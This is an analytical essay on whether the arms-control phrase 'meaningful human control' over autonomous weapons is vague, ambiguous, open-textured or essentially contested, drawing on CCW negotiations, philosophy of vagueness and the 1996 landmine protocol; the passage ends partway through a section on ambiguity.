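# Is "meaningful human control" vague, ambiguous, open-textured or essentially contested?

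## The phrase and the complaints about its clarity

Many governments and campaign groups want the law on autonomous weapons to require meaningful human control, under which people would keep a substantive degree of control over the force that weapons apply. An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, proposed the requirement in 2013, and diplomats took up the wording within a year. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Critics complained almost at once that the wording was unclear, and they were still doing so in April 2026.

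Weapons of this kind already exist. A sensor-fused munition, for example, flies to an area its crew has chosen, searches it for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. Article 36 (2014) pointed out in a briefing for diplomats that, after launch, the commander cannot choose what the munition hits inside the area. A tractor or a school bus might also match the pattern. A requirement of meaningful human control ought to settle whether the commander still controls the attack, having chosen the place and the moment.

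Some campaigners define autonomous weapons in terms of meaningful human control. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, cites texts that define an autonomous weapon as one that operates "without" or "beyond" such control. Under that definition, nobody could ever exercise meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon, and a reader who finds the phrase unclear cannot tell which weapons are autonomous. Defining the weapon by its functions, selecting and engaging targets, avoids both problems.

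### From a British promise to the Geneva talks

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

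Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) compared the promise with the doctrine and warned that British policy needed more detail if it was not to be "so ambiguous as to be meaningless". The promise excluded too little, because anyone who sends out a weapon sets some parameters of its mission and so, in a thin sense, controls it. Article 36 tried to make the promise clearer by asking for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the phrase that critics now call unclear. It also said roughly what such control would require. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, the system's reasons for proposing a particular object as a target, and the weapon's effects. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. Article 36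 described the list as open to additions.

In November 2013 Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva, to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, among them landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can keep a wording out of any agreed text. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) used the phrase in a question: "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" The parties agreed to hold four days of informal expert talks in May 2014. Delegations from 87 countries came, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, and Article 36 used its opening statement to propose the phrase as the focus of discussion.

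The phrase was well received there. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, from the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, described the need for such control over targeting and attack decisions as the meeting's "primary point of common ground". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, was more guarded. It reported that many states had welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion while others wanted further study, and it called the idea "intuitively appealing even if the concept is not precisely defined". It also noted that speakers were dropping the last three words, "over individual attacks". Informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the parties moved the talks to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to *Keeping Control* (2017), a report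 by the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

### The American wording

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, some months before Article 36 coined "meaningful human control". The Department told designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by UNIDIR. In its 2014 briefing, Article 36 counted "appropriate" human judgement among the terms for the same or a similar concept.

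At a CCW meeting in November 2015, the American delegation called the phrase "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons, and said that it preferred to speak of human judgment, as Reaching Critical Will reported. The United States gave a fuller reason in its submission to a report by the UN Secretary-General in 2024. Masoud Zamani quotes the submission in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). It says, "A focus on 'control' would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". It also argues that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

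The choice between "judgment" and "control" has practical effects. A commander who fires a sensor-fused munition exercises judgment when she decides that the area, the time and the weapon are right, but she has no control over the munition after launch. She can satisfy a rule about judgment at launch, whereas a rule about control may require something of her, or of someone else, until impact.

It is also strange to call an unclear phrase "too narrow", because a government can judge a rule too narrow only if it thinks it knows what the rule excludes. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and the Americans defend its looseness as a merit. Whatever their other disagreements with Article 36, this evidence suggests that they object to how much the phrase requires.

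### Four ways for a term to be unclear

People call a phrase vague whenever it doesn't give them the information they want, which can happen for different reasons. In *Vagueness in Law and Language* (1994), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished ambiguity, vagueness and contestability. These and open texture are all kinds of indeterminacy, the general word for any way a term can leave unsettled whether it applies.

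A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" has one meaning, and everybody agrees that a man of two metres is tall and a man of a metre and a half is not. But a man of 1.79 metres is a borderline case. We cannot say whether he is tall, even if we know all the facts, including his exact height.

An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, and the context does not show which one the speaker intends. Two firms might sign a contract for "biweekly" deliveries, with one expecting a lorry twice a week and the other once a fortnight. Each firm has a clear schedule in mind, so one question before signing would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

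Contestability is harder to get rid of. For example, a father's will might direct his two children to divide his house "fairly". The son says this means equal shares. The daughter, who nursed their father for six years, says a fair division reflects what each of them gave. They know the same facts and understand each other, but they disagree about what fairness requires. The philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested concept" for an evaluative concept whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with reasons on each side.

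Open texture is the ever-present possibility that a word whose meaning is clear in all known cases will not settle a case nobody foresaw. The term goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in the 1940s. For example, "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who bore a child was always the woman whose egg it grew from. When doctors learned to implant one woman's egg in another woman, the word's existing use did not determine which of them was the mother.

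A term can have more than one of these problems at once. "Fairly" in the father's will is vague as well as contested, because even children who agreed to reward the nursing might not know how many square metres to give for six years of it.

### What the critics object to

At the second CCW expert meeting, in April 2015, several states doubted that the phrase added anything and judged it "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the report of the chairman, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, which Crootof quotes. These adjectives describe different faults. A vague term has no sharp boundary, while a subjective one is applied differently by different people. UNIDIR had found "meaningful" subjective the year before, on the ground that people "give different meanings to the same sets of facts". "Unclear" could cover any fault. Biontino's report also contains a warning that the phrase,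 as a legal criterion, could undermine the existing law on targeting "by introducing ambiguity". Ambiguity in the strict sense is another fault again, but the word probably wasn't meant strictly. Diplomats do not choose between "vague" and "ambiguous" with Waldron's distinction in mind, so their adjectives are poor evidence of what troubled them.

Supporters of the phrase had doubts too. The Czech delegation wanted the decision to end a life to stay under meaningful human control, but said in the same statement that the "challenging part" was to establish what precisely this would entail. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, that without a clear definition the phrase might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They also asked what the phrase adds, since the laws of war already regulate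 every weapon, and no definition would remove that worry.

Article 36 replied in its *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* by inviting states to push for focused work on the phrase at future meetings if they found it too vague. This fits with *Key elements of meaningful human control*, written for the group a year later by Richard Moyes (2016), which says the word "meaningful" marks a need for further definition. The reply is a good one for a state that is waiting for a definition, but it is less useful to two states that want opposite definitions.

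Merel Ekelhof makes the bluntest complaint in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where she writes that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". In an earlier version of the argument, published as *Autonomous weapons* on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2018, she compared the proposed definitions and found them much alike, with the disputes "mostly confined to the margins". She objects instead that negotiators look only at the operator and the weapon at the moment of use.

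Ekelhof makes the case with a routine bombing mission. An F-16 takes off on a night of cloud and heavy rain to strike a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Headquarters staff, including legal advisers, have already approved the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach its coordinates, cannot see the compound, and presses the release when the computer suggests. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue is hardly an informed decision, but the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target. She then sets the question aside as possibly the wrong one. In a mission like this, many people exercise control at different stages, and she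 thinks negotiators should ask who is to exercise it "and over what".

This case involves no autonomous weapon, and the bomb flies to coordinates that people gave it. If the phrase does not settle whether there is meaningful human control even with an ordinary manned aircraft, new technology cannot be the source of the trouble, so open texture is the wrong diagnosis here. More detail about how much time the pilot had or what the pilot could see would not help either. The phrase does not state what is to be controlled, so it has as many meanings as there are candidate objects of control. In Waldron's terms, Ekelhof has found an ambiguity, though she does not call it one.

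Zamani concludes in the Lieber Institute essay that meaningful human control has "yet to establish a clear and enforceable standard". Among other evidence, he cites the 2013 paper, which he finds confusing because Article 36 first demanded control as a duty in every attack and then used it as a test for which weapons to ban. This objection is weak because a duty to control every attack implies a ban on weapons that nobody can control in that way, and Article 36 itself called the prohibition "attendant" on the obligation.

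He does better when he separates a structural framework from an operational standard. The framework consists of legal reviews and design rules that people apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and the standard is a test for decisions in combat. He thinks the phrase works tolerably as a framework and badly as a standard. If he is right, two people can both endorse meaningful human control while one means rules for procurement officers and the other means rules for soldiers, which is again an ambiguity.

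Zamani also mentions in passing a disagreement about the phrase that may matter more. Some participants treat the phrase as a moral imperative that protects human dignity in war, others as an operational test that keeps human agency first in decision-making, and others as a means of securing compliance with existing law. He attributes the difference to the "values and norms" of the people who propose the definitions. This describes a contested concept, yet he closes by asking for a "well-defined, enforceable" one, as if the disagreement came only from careless drafting.

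In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2 April 2026), Arthur Holland Michel blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure of the CCW talks and calls it "too vague to be of any practical use". He writes that, to those who want a total ban, meaningful control implies that a person keeps a hand on the trigger. To others, it can extend to everybody who develops and deploys the weapon, so that an engineer who codes part of the targeting software exercises a degree of control, even if the weapon later makes its own decisions in battle.

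These people disagree about what kind of control the phrase means, not about a borderline case. However carefully the engineer did her work, the advocate of a ban would still deny that coding is the kind of control he means. Holland Michel himself switches words within the paragraph and calls the problem "this ambiguity". The phrase could still be called vague if both readings were placed on a single scale, the distance between a human decision and the moment of harm, and the dispute were about where on that scale control stops being meaningful. But people who disagree about a cut-off usually agree on what they are measuring, and nothing in his account suggests that these parties do.

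He also objects that the phrase is too passive, because a user may have a switch that stops the weapon and never touch it. He would therefore replace "meaningful" with "mindful". This objection concerns what the phrase demands, and it would stand even if everybody understood the phrase in the same way.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose the CCW parties agreed that a human being must have at least thirty seconds to consider each attack. That would settle the matter for a state whose only question was how much time is enough. The number is arbitrary, like a speed limit, but it works because such a state already accepted the need for a minimum, just as drivers already agreed that the road needed a limit.

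Under the rule, someone in Ekelhof's mission must have the thirty seconds, but it could be either the pilot above the clouds or the staff officer who approved the compound before take-off. The parties would have to specify which, since changing the number of seconds would not settle it. If they want the same thing and have merely failed to name the person, this is still a drafting problem.

Two states could sign a rule requiring thirty seconds of human review but want it for different reasons. One might value the review because people catch mistakes that machines miss, while the other might hold that a person should decide on a killing whatever the machine's record. When a weapon appears that makes fewer mistakes than its operators, the first state will have reason to drop the rule and the second will not. They will then find that they agreed on the number of seconds but not on the purpose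 of the rule, and a more precise number would not have prevented this.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Two governments may disagree only about whether twenty seconds or forty are enough, and a mediator who tells them that they hold irreconcilable views of human dignity could prevent them from agreeing on a treaty.

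## Vagueness: where enough control ends and too little begins

Perhaps everybody knows what meaningful human control is, and nobody has said how much of it the law should demand. The best evidence for this view is Crootof's description of two operators whom hardly anyone would argue about. One is well trained and well informed, watches a weapon system and approves everything it does, and she clearly has meaningful human control. The other is poorly trained, knows nothing about the target and pushes a button every time a red light goes on. Crootof calls her "merely a human rubber stamp". Between the two, she writes, "the grey area is wide".

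Her example from the grey area is cyber defence. Attacks on a network can come faster than a person can react, so relying on a person to approve each defensive action would be dangerous. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, describes another hard case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and it prompts its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Like Ekelhof, Trabucco wants to look beyond the operator, but it is still fair to ask whether the operator had enough control, because fifteen seconds gives some time to decide but perhaps not enough.

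A rule demanding complete control would avoid the grey area, but no weapon could satisfy it. In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, Lisa Miracchi (2021) says the phrase cannot require total information, infallibility, or the ability to abort throughout the attack. An archer has never had any of these. Miracchi also quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who hold that a pilot has meaningful human control when firing at a target beyond visual range. The pilot knows of that target only through sensors, and computers guide the missile. If the phrase requires less than complete control but more than rubber-stamping, its wording doesn't specify where between them the line falls.

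### Counting down from 600 seconds

Suppose a weapon picks out targets but fires only if its operator approves. She is well trained, and her screen shows her everything the intelligence staff know. Only the time she has to study each target varies. With 600 seconds, she is in the position of Crootof's informed operator. With zero seconds, she must answer before she has looked at the target, so despite her training she is no better placed than the woman with the red light.

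Let $M(n)$ mean "an operator with $n$ seconds to review the target has meaningful human control over the attack". The argument has two premises:

1. $M(600)$.
2. For every whole number $n$ from 1 to 600, if $M(n)$, then $M(n-1)$.

Putting 600 into the second premise gives $M(599)$, and putting in 599 gives $M(598)$. After 600 steps we reach $M(0)$, the claim that an operator who must answer before she looks has meaningful human control. That is absurd, yet nobody disputes the first premise, and every step uses the same elementary inference: if A then B; A; therefore B.

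This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the original puzzle, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, one grain of wheat never makes the difference between a heap and something less. The example of the operator's seconds meets the three conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives for an argument of this kind: the cases must lie in order along a scale that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true at one end and false at the other.

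The second premise is convincing because anyone who could judge a target properly in 600 seconds could presumably also do so in 599. Philosophers call a word tolerant if, whenever it applies in one case, it also applies in any case that differs by a tiny amount. A second may matter when the operator has very little time, since going from two seconds to one halves it, but the premise remains convincing if we count in milliseconds. The same drop then takes a thousand steps, and no human could notice any one of them.

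If we reject the second premise, we must accept that control exists at some exact number of seconds, such as 47, but not at one second fewer. The argument also works in reverse. An operator with zero seconds lacks meaningful control, and one more second cannot supply it, so an operator with ten minutes lacks it too. A government that wants fast weapons could use the countdown and a campaigner for a total ban could use the count upwards, and their arguments would be equally strong.

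The encyclopedia also describes a "forced march" version. At a conference, this would mean the chair asking a delegate whether 600 seconds is enough, then 599, and so on down. If she says yes at the start and no at the end, she must change her answer somewhere, and she will have no good reason for changing it at that point. She may still understand the phrase, just as people understand "bald" without being able to say how many hairs make a man stop being bald. So if the phrase is merely vague, the delegates' failure to name a cut-off does not show that they are confused or mean different things.

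### Several scales at once

The first of Crootof's two operators has training, information and an active part in each decision, and the second has none of these. The countdown kept training and information fixed, so it doesn't cover a well-trained operator who gets no information or a novice who gets all of it.

The philosopher William Alston distinguished two kinds of vagueness. A term has vagueness of degree when it lacks a cut-off on one scale, as "tall" does for height. It has combinatory vagueness when several conditions bear on whether it applies and no rule fixes how many are needed or in what combination. Alston's example, according to *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, is "religion". An activity that meets all the usual criteria is a religion and one that meets none is not, but when an activity meets only a middling number, the word neither applies nor fails to apply. In *Vagueness*,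 Paul Égré (2026) similarly separates setting a threshold from deciding which features matter and how to weigh them.

Meaningful human control seems to have both kinds of vagueness. Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* groups the relevant conditions under headings that include awareness, context control, predictability and accountability. A weapon can do well on one of these and badly on another. Two invented weapons illustrate this. Each fires when the review time runs out unless its operator calls off the attack. The scores in brackets, out of ten, are one possible rating of how much control each feature leaves her.

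| | Coastal battery | Loitering drone |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for each target | 60 seconds (8) | 10 seconds (3) |
| Area searched | 400 square kilometres (2) | 4 square kilometres (9) |
| Time active | 12 hours (3) | 20 minutes (8) |

The battery gives its operator six times as much review time as the drone does. But it searches an area a hundred times as large, where she can know much less about who is present, and it stays active 36 times as long, while her information ages and her attention drifts. If the three conditions count equally, the drone scores about 6.7 on average and the battery about 4.3. If review time counts for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, the battery scores 6.9 and the drone 4.1. With the rest of the weight split equally, the battery overtakes the drone when review time counts for a little over half. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't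 settle whether review time should count for that much. The scores, such as a three for ten seconds of review, were also choices.

Some weapons can be ranked without weighting the factors. A third weapon that allowed 90 seconds, searched three square kilometres and stayed active for a quarter of an hour would leave its operator with more control than either of the others. Combinatory vagueness therefore leaves gaps in the ranking but does not make every ranking a matter of taste. A threshold for seconds alone would not fill those gaps. A minimum of thirty seconds would allow the battery and forbid the drone, which many people might think the wrong way round. All this is still vagueness, provided that the parties mean the same thing by "control" and want it for the same reasons.

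### What follows for a lawmaker

Luke Hunt's *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation* (2016) notes that most of the literature on vague law is about how far legislators could have written more precisely, or whether vagueness is useful to them. Theories of vagueness address the prior question of what makes a borderline case unclear. Suppose an operator with 40 seconds is such a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* sets out several rival answers, three of which have different consequences for whoever writes the rule.

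Epistemicists hold that the phrase has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. Timothy Williamson, for example, thinks our collective use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated to trace. On this view, the second premise of the countdown is false, because one particular second does make the difference. A lawmaker who writes "40 seconds" has almost certainly missed the true boundary, so she has changed the requirement slightly, though nobody could show it. Before she wrote the number, a commander who allowed 39 seconds might have been breaking the rule with no way of finding out.

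According to supervaluationists, the phrase has many acceptable precise readings, such as "at least 30 seconds" and "at least 31", and our usage does not single one out. A statement is true if it is true on all of these readings. The operator with ten minutes has control on every reading, the one with no time has it on none, and the one with 40 seconds has it on some. A lawmaker who picks an acceptable reading completes the phrase without contradicting it. Oddly, the theory also makes "There is a last second at which control exists" true, because it is true on every reading, although no particular second is the last on all of them.

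Degree theorists say that "she has meaningful human control" can be partly true, perhaps to degree 0.5. Each step of the countdown is then very slightly less than true, and the small losses add up. But a strike is either lawful or unlawful, so somebody must still decide what degree is enough. The theory also suggests a way to combine conditions, because its usual rule makes an "and" statement as true as its least true part. By that rule the drone, whose lowest score is three, ranks slightly above the battery, whose lowest is two. The result still depends on measuring seconds and square kilometres on a common scale, which is the same choice that made the weights difficult.

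If a lawmaker allows weapons with enough control, bans those with too little and requires a special review for those in between, she has two lines to draw instead of one. Philosophers call this difficulty higher-order vagueness, because it is also unclear where the unclear cases begin. On all three theories, she does better to choose a line and acknowledge that the choice is hers.

### Numbers for landmines

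The CCW has adopted a vague standard before. Its original landmine protocol, from 1980, allowed armies to scatter mines from aircraft or by artillery only in areas with military objectives, and only if they could accurately record where the mines lay or fitted each one with "an effective neutralizing mechanism" (text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross). The mechanism had to make the mine harmless or destroy it once the mine was expected to have served its military purpose. The protocol did not say how reliable an "effective" mechanism had to be, and an army could keep its mines active for as long as it saw a military purpose in them. John Ryle, in *Mines*, reports that the protocol's provisions were "widely agreed to be vague and unenforceable".

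In 1996 the parties added numerical limits to the rule. Under *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines of this scattered kind may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that shuts it down, for instance when a battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works after 120 days. The parties applied the same limits to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. They also defined a detectable mine as one that gives a signal equivalent to that of eight grammes of iron. The amended protocol came into force on 3 December 1998, and the United Nations' record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 106 parties.

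This is good evidence that stipulating a line can work, and in the same forum that has struggled with autonomous weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we judge a stipulated line by how simple and useful it is and how well it preserves the cases that were already clear, not by whether it is true. Thirty days does well on these tests, even though no argument shows that 30 days is right and 31 wrong. Thirty years would not do well. In the same way, a lawmaker could defend a minimum of 20 seconds or of 60 for the invented operator, but not a minimum of zero. The choice is arbitrary only within the grey area, where nobody had a better answer.

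A more serious problem is that one number cannot cover several scales. The mine rule has two scales, days and failure rates, and its drafters set a limit on each, so they did not have to weigh one against the other. A rule on control could do the same, for example by requiring at least 30 seconds of review, an area of no more than ten square kilometres and no more than an hour of activity. Both invented weapons would then fail, the battery on area and duration and the drone on review time.

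However, a limit on every scale rules out some sensible trade-offs. A ship's crew may have only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, over open sea with no civilians nearby. Crootof points out that defensive systems can track and engage a threat before any human knows it exists, and that requiring a person's active participation might expose troops to needless risk. The drafters would need exceptions for such cases. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Miracchi quotes, propose keeping all weapons at low levels of autonomy unless states have agreed to list them as exceptions. The mine protocol also has exceptions. For example, mines that throw their fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees may stand above ground without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them is close by and keeps civilians out.

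Review time is also a weaker measure of control than a mine's lifetime is of danger. A mine that has destroyed itself can no longer kill anybody, but an operator given thirty seconds to think may spend them waiting to press the button. Crootof's rubber stamp could therefore comply with any minimum review time. Drafters can specify how much time is enough far more easily than how much thought is enough. What the screen shows the operator matters as well. Trabucco suggests in her essay for the Modern War Institute that an operator might respond differently to a 95 per cent chance that the target is hostile than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not.

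The parties did not put numbers everywhere. For scattered mines other than anti-personnel mines, the amended protocol still requires an "effective" mechanism only "to the extent feasible". It also still requires armies to warn civilians "unless circumstances do not permit", one of the phrases Ryle had singled out in the old text.

The numbers also did not end the argument about anti-personnel mines. In September 1997, before the new limits came into force, a separate treaty banned these mines. Advocates of a ban had argued, as Crootof recounts, that the mines were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States had replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. The numbers addressed concerns about how long mines stayed in the ground, but not the objection to the mines themselves, since a mine with a thirty-day life still cannot distinguish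 a soldier from a child during those thirty days.

### A vague rule without a judge

Even a successful stipulation leaves some vagueness. A rule about thirty seconds of review needs a defined starting point, which could be when the target appears on the screen or when the operator turns to look at it. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law and, more tentatively, that the unsettled cases are not trivial or marginal. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he argues that the law's other resources are commonly vague too, not only its wording. In *Vagueness and Legal Theory* (2009), he argues that theories on which vague laws leave judges no discretion cannot cope with higher-order vagueness. If Endicott is right, vagueness is normal in law, and critics of "meaningful human control" need to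 show that its vagueness is worse than usual.

Crootof thinks a ban on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could work like two existing rules in the law of war, which ban weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" and those that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Both rules clearly forbid some weapons and clearly permit others, but leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. She thinks states would gradually give the new ban content by applying it when they review new weapons.

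The comparison with domestic law is limited, though, because judges there settle disputes over whether a driver's speed was reasonable, and later drivers can learn from their decisions. Governments review the new weapons they want to acquire, often in secret. The amended mine protocol has no court either, and its parties undertake to consult each other if a problem of interpretation arises. A vague requirement of meaningful human control would still rule out the operator with the red light, because no government could publicly defend her control as meaningful. For a weapon in the grey area, the lawyers of the state that built it would make the first and often the only ruling.

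## Ambiguity: several meanings of control, and control over what

When lawyers in different states rule on their own states' weapons, they may be answering different questions. Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X takes it to require a person's informed approval of each action the weapon might take. State Y takes it to require an operator who can oversee the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming is enough, since people wrote it. The human is usually said to be "in the loop" in X, "on the loop" in Y and "off the loop" in Z.

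Suppose X, Y and Z all sign a treaty that requires meaningful human control over every weapon. The Harpy, a munition that UNIDIR listed in 2014 among weapons armies had already deployed, searches a wide area and attacks without human approval of the specific target. X's lawyers will find it unlawful. Z's will find it lawful because people programmed it, and Y's will ask whether anyone can watch it and call it off. None of them considers the Harpy a borderline case or has missed a fact about it.

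A thirty-second minimum would not resolve the ambiguity either. X would give its operators thirty seconds to approve, Y would give them thirty seconds to veto, and Z would argue that the months its programmers spent already met the requirement.

The three states are invented, but Crootof cites real speakers for two of them. For X she cites Thomas Nash of Article 36, who told the CCW meeting of May 2014 that control can be seen to require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". For Z she cites a blog post about the same meeting, in which Charli Carpenter reported that an American delegate had implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, because their creators are responsible for the programming. Crootof cites nobody for Y, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a proposal about how soldiers and robots should work together, comes close to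 that position. It defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention" over what the system does.

The evidence for Z is the weakest. The delegate's remark is second-hand, and Carpenter reported it as being about control, not *meaningful* control. But UNIDIR also expected some people to argue that good design gives humans sufficient control over a reliable and predictable system, even if nobody decides on each attack.

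If the senses do differ, some exchanges in Geneva are easier to understand. In 2015 the American delegation called the phrase tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons. That was a fair description of X's requirement, but a year earlier an American delegate had apparently relied on a sense in which the phrase bans almost nothing.

### Control with nobody at the controls

Philosophers have added a sense that matches none of the three. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street, but his phobia keeps him from acting on that reason, so he lacks the control that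 responsibility requires. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but they are not her own. The paper treats a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over it.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and that people be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. This holds however many layers of software or machinery lie between a human being and the final effects.

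Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does to the proper moral understanding of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, (a) what the system can do and what effects using it might have, and (b) that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her, given her role and what the system does in the world.

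The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A weapon must likewise detect children near the target if there are any, and detect none if there are none. It must also behave differently when that difference would matter to the people whose reasons it serves. A good record is not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by looking for snow in the background.

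A weapon could satisfy the tracking condition with nobody involved at the moment of attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar but would not want it to strike with civilians within 200 metres. The drone reliably recognises radars and civilians in all the conditions it might meet, and flies home if it sees a civilian that close. It strikes while its radio is off and the commander is asleep. It has still responded to her reasons, and the tracing condition also holds if she understood the drone and accepts that she must answer for what it does.

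Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They reject other writers' demand that an operator take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, arguing that a person in control need not be close to the effect in space or time. The reasons the weapon tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's. But the two authors do not think current weapons qualify. In their view, a robot that could start an attack without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, because it could not tell civilians from combatants well enough. They also doubt that busy commanders understand such systems as well as the tracing condition requires.

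State X would reject the sleeping commander, who approved no particular attack. Conversely, suppose an operator studies a live picture, has all the information that X asks for, and approves a missile strike. While the missile is in the air, a school bus stops beside the target, and the missile flies on. The operator gave the informed approval that X requires, but the weapon did not respond to a fact that would have changed the operator's mind, so on a strict reading the tracking condition fails. The tracking condition therefore doesn't fit on the scale from more human involvement to less on which X, Y and Z can be placed, because it can fail where X is satisfied and hold where X is not.

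Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee decent behaviour either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon serves her reasons and she is clearly to blame.

People who use the phrase in these different senses can seem to contradict each other when they do not. *Meaningful Human Command* describes a tension between the benefits of autonomy and the reluctance to give up human control, and proposes the term "command" instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that high autonomy can and should go together with human control. A reader could accept both claims, because an operator's power to intervene at any moment limits how autonomous a weapon can be, but a weapon can respond to human reasons without anyone intervening.

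### The three words

UNIDIR suggested in 2014 that states consider the different interpretations of "meaningful", "human" and "control". Many interpretations are grammatically possible, but only some matter for weapons.

"Meaningful" most naturally describes the control, and on that reading an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful human control. But it could also describe the human, so that the phrase would require a person who is trained and alert. This reading has some support in the weapons debate. The Center for a New American Security's list of essential components, which Crootof reproduces, includes proper training for operators. Zamani objects in the Lieber Institute essay that training bears on the operator's competence and doesn't imply any particular degree of control over the weapon. "Meaningful" could even refer to the things that matter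 in life, over which humans ought to keep control. Diplomats don't use the phrase in that sense, although many of them would agree that humans ought to keep control over killing.

"Human" can describe who has the control or what the control is like. If it describes what the control is like, a machine could have human control by deciding as a person would. Few people in Geneva want that, but the tracking condition moves some way towards it because it relies heavily on the machine's own responses. If "human" describes who has the control, there are several candidates. X and Y mean the operator, Z means the programmer, and Zamani's structural framework gives a large part to governments. The people the weapon is aimed at are also human, and a soldier who surrenders is trying to control what happens next, but supporters of the phrase don't have that in mind.

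"Human control" of a system might mean control over the data from which it learned, the information that reaches it, its output, or the settings in which people allow it to work. In the weapons debate, most speakers mean control over the output, which is what the weapon strikes. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, as Crootof quotes it, also asks for limits on the operational environment and on the space and time in which the weapon works. A commander can keep to those limits without influencing any individual choice of target.

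### Two meanings, or one meaning with a gap

A phrase is not ambiguous just because two people understand it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man who orders filet mignon. If a waiter brings it raw, the man will say that this isn't what he meant, but he would not complain if a butcher did. "Filet mignon" has one meaning in both cases, which leaves open whether the meat is cooked. The entry notes that people also call this ambiguity in everyday talk.

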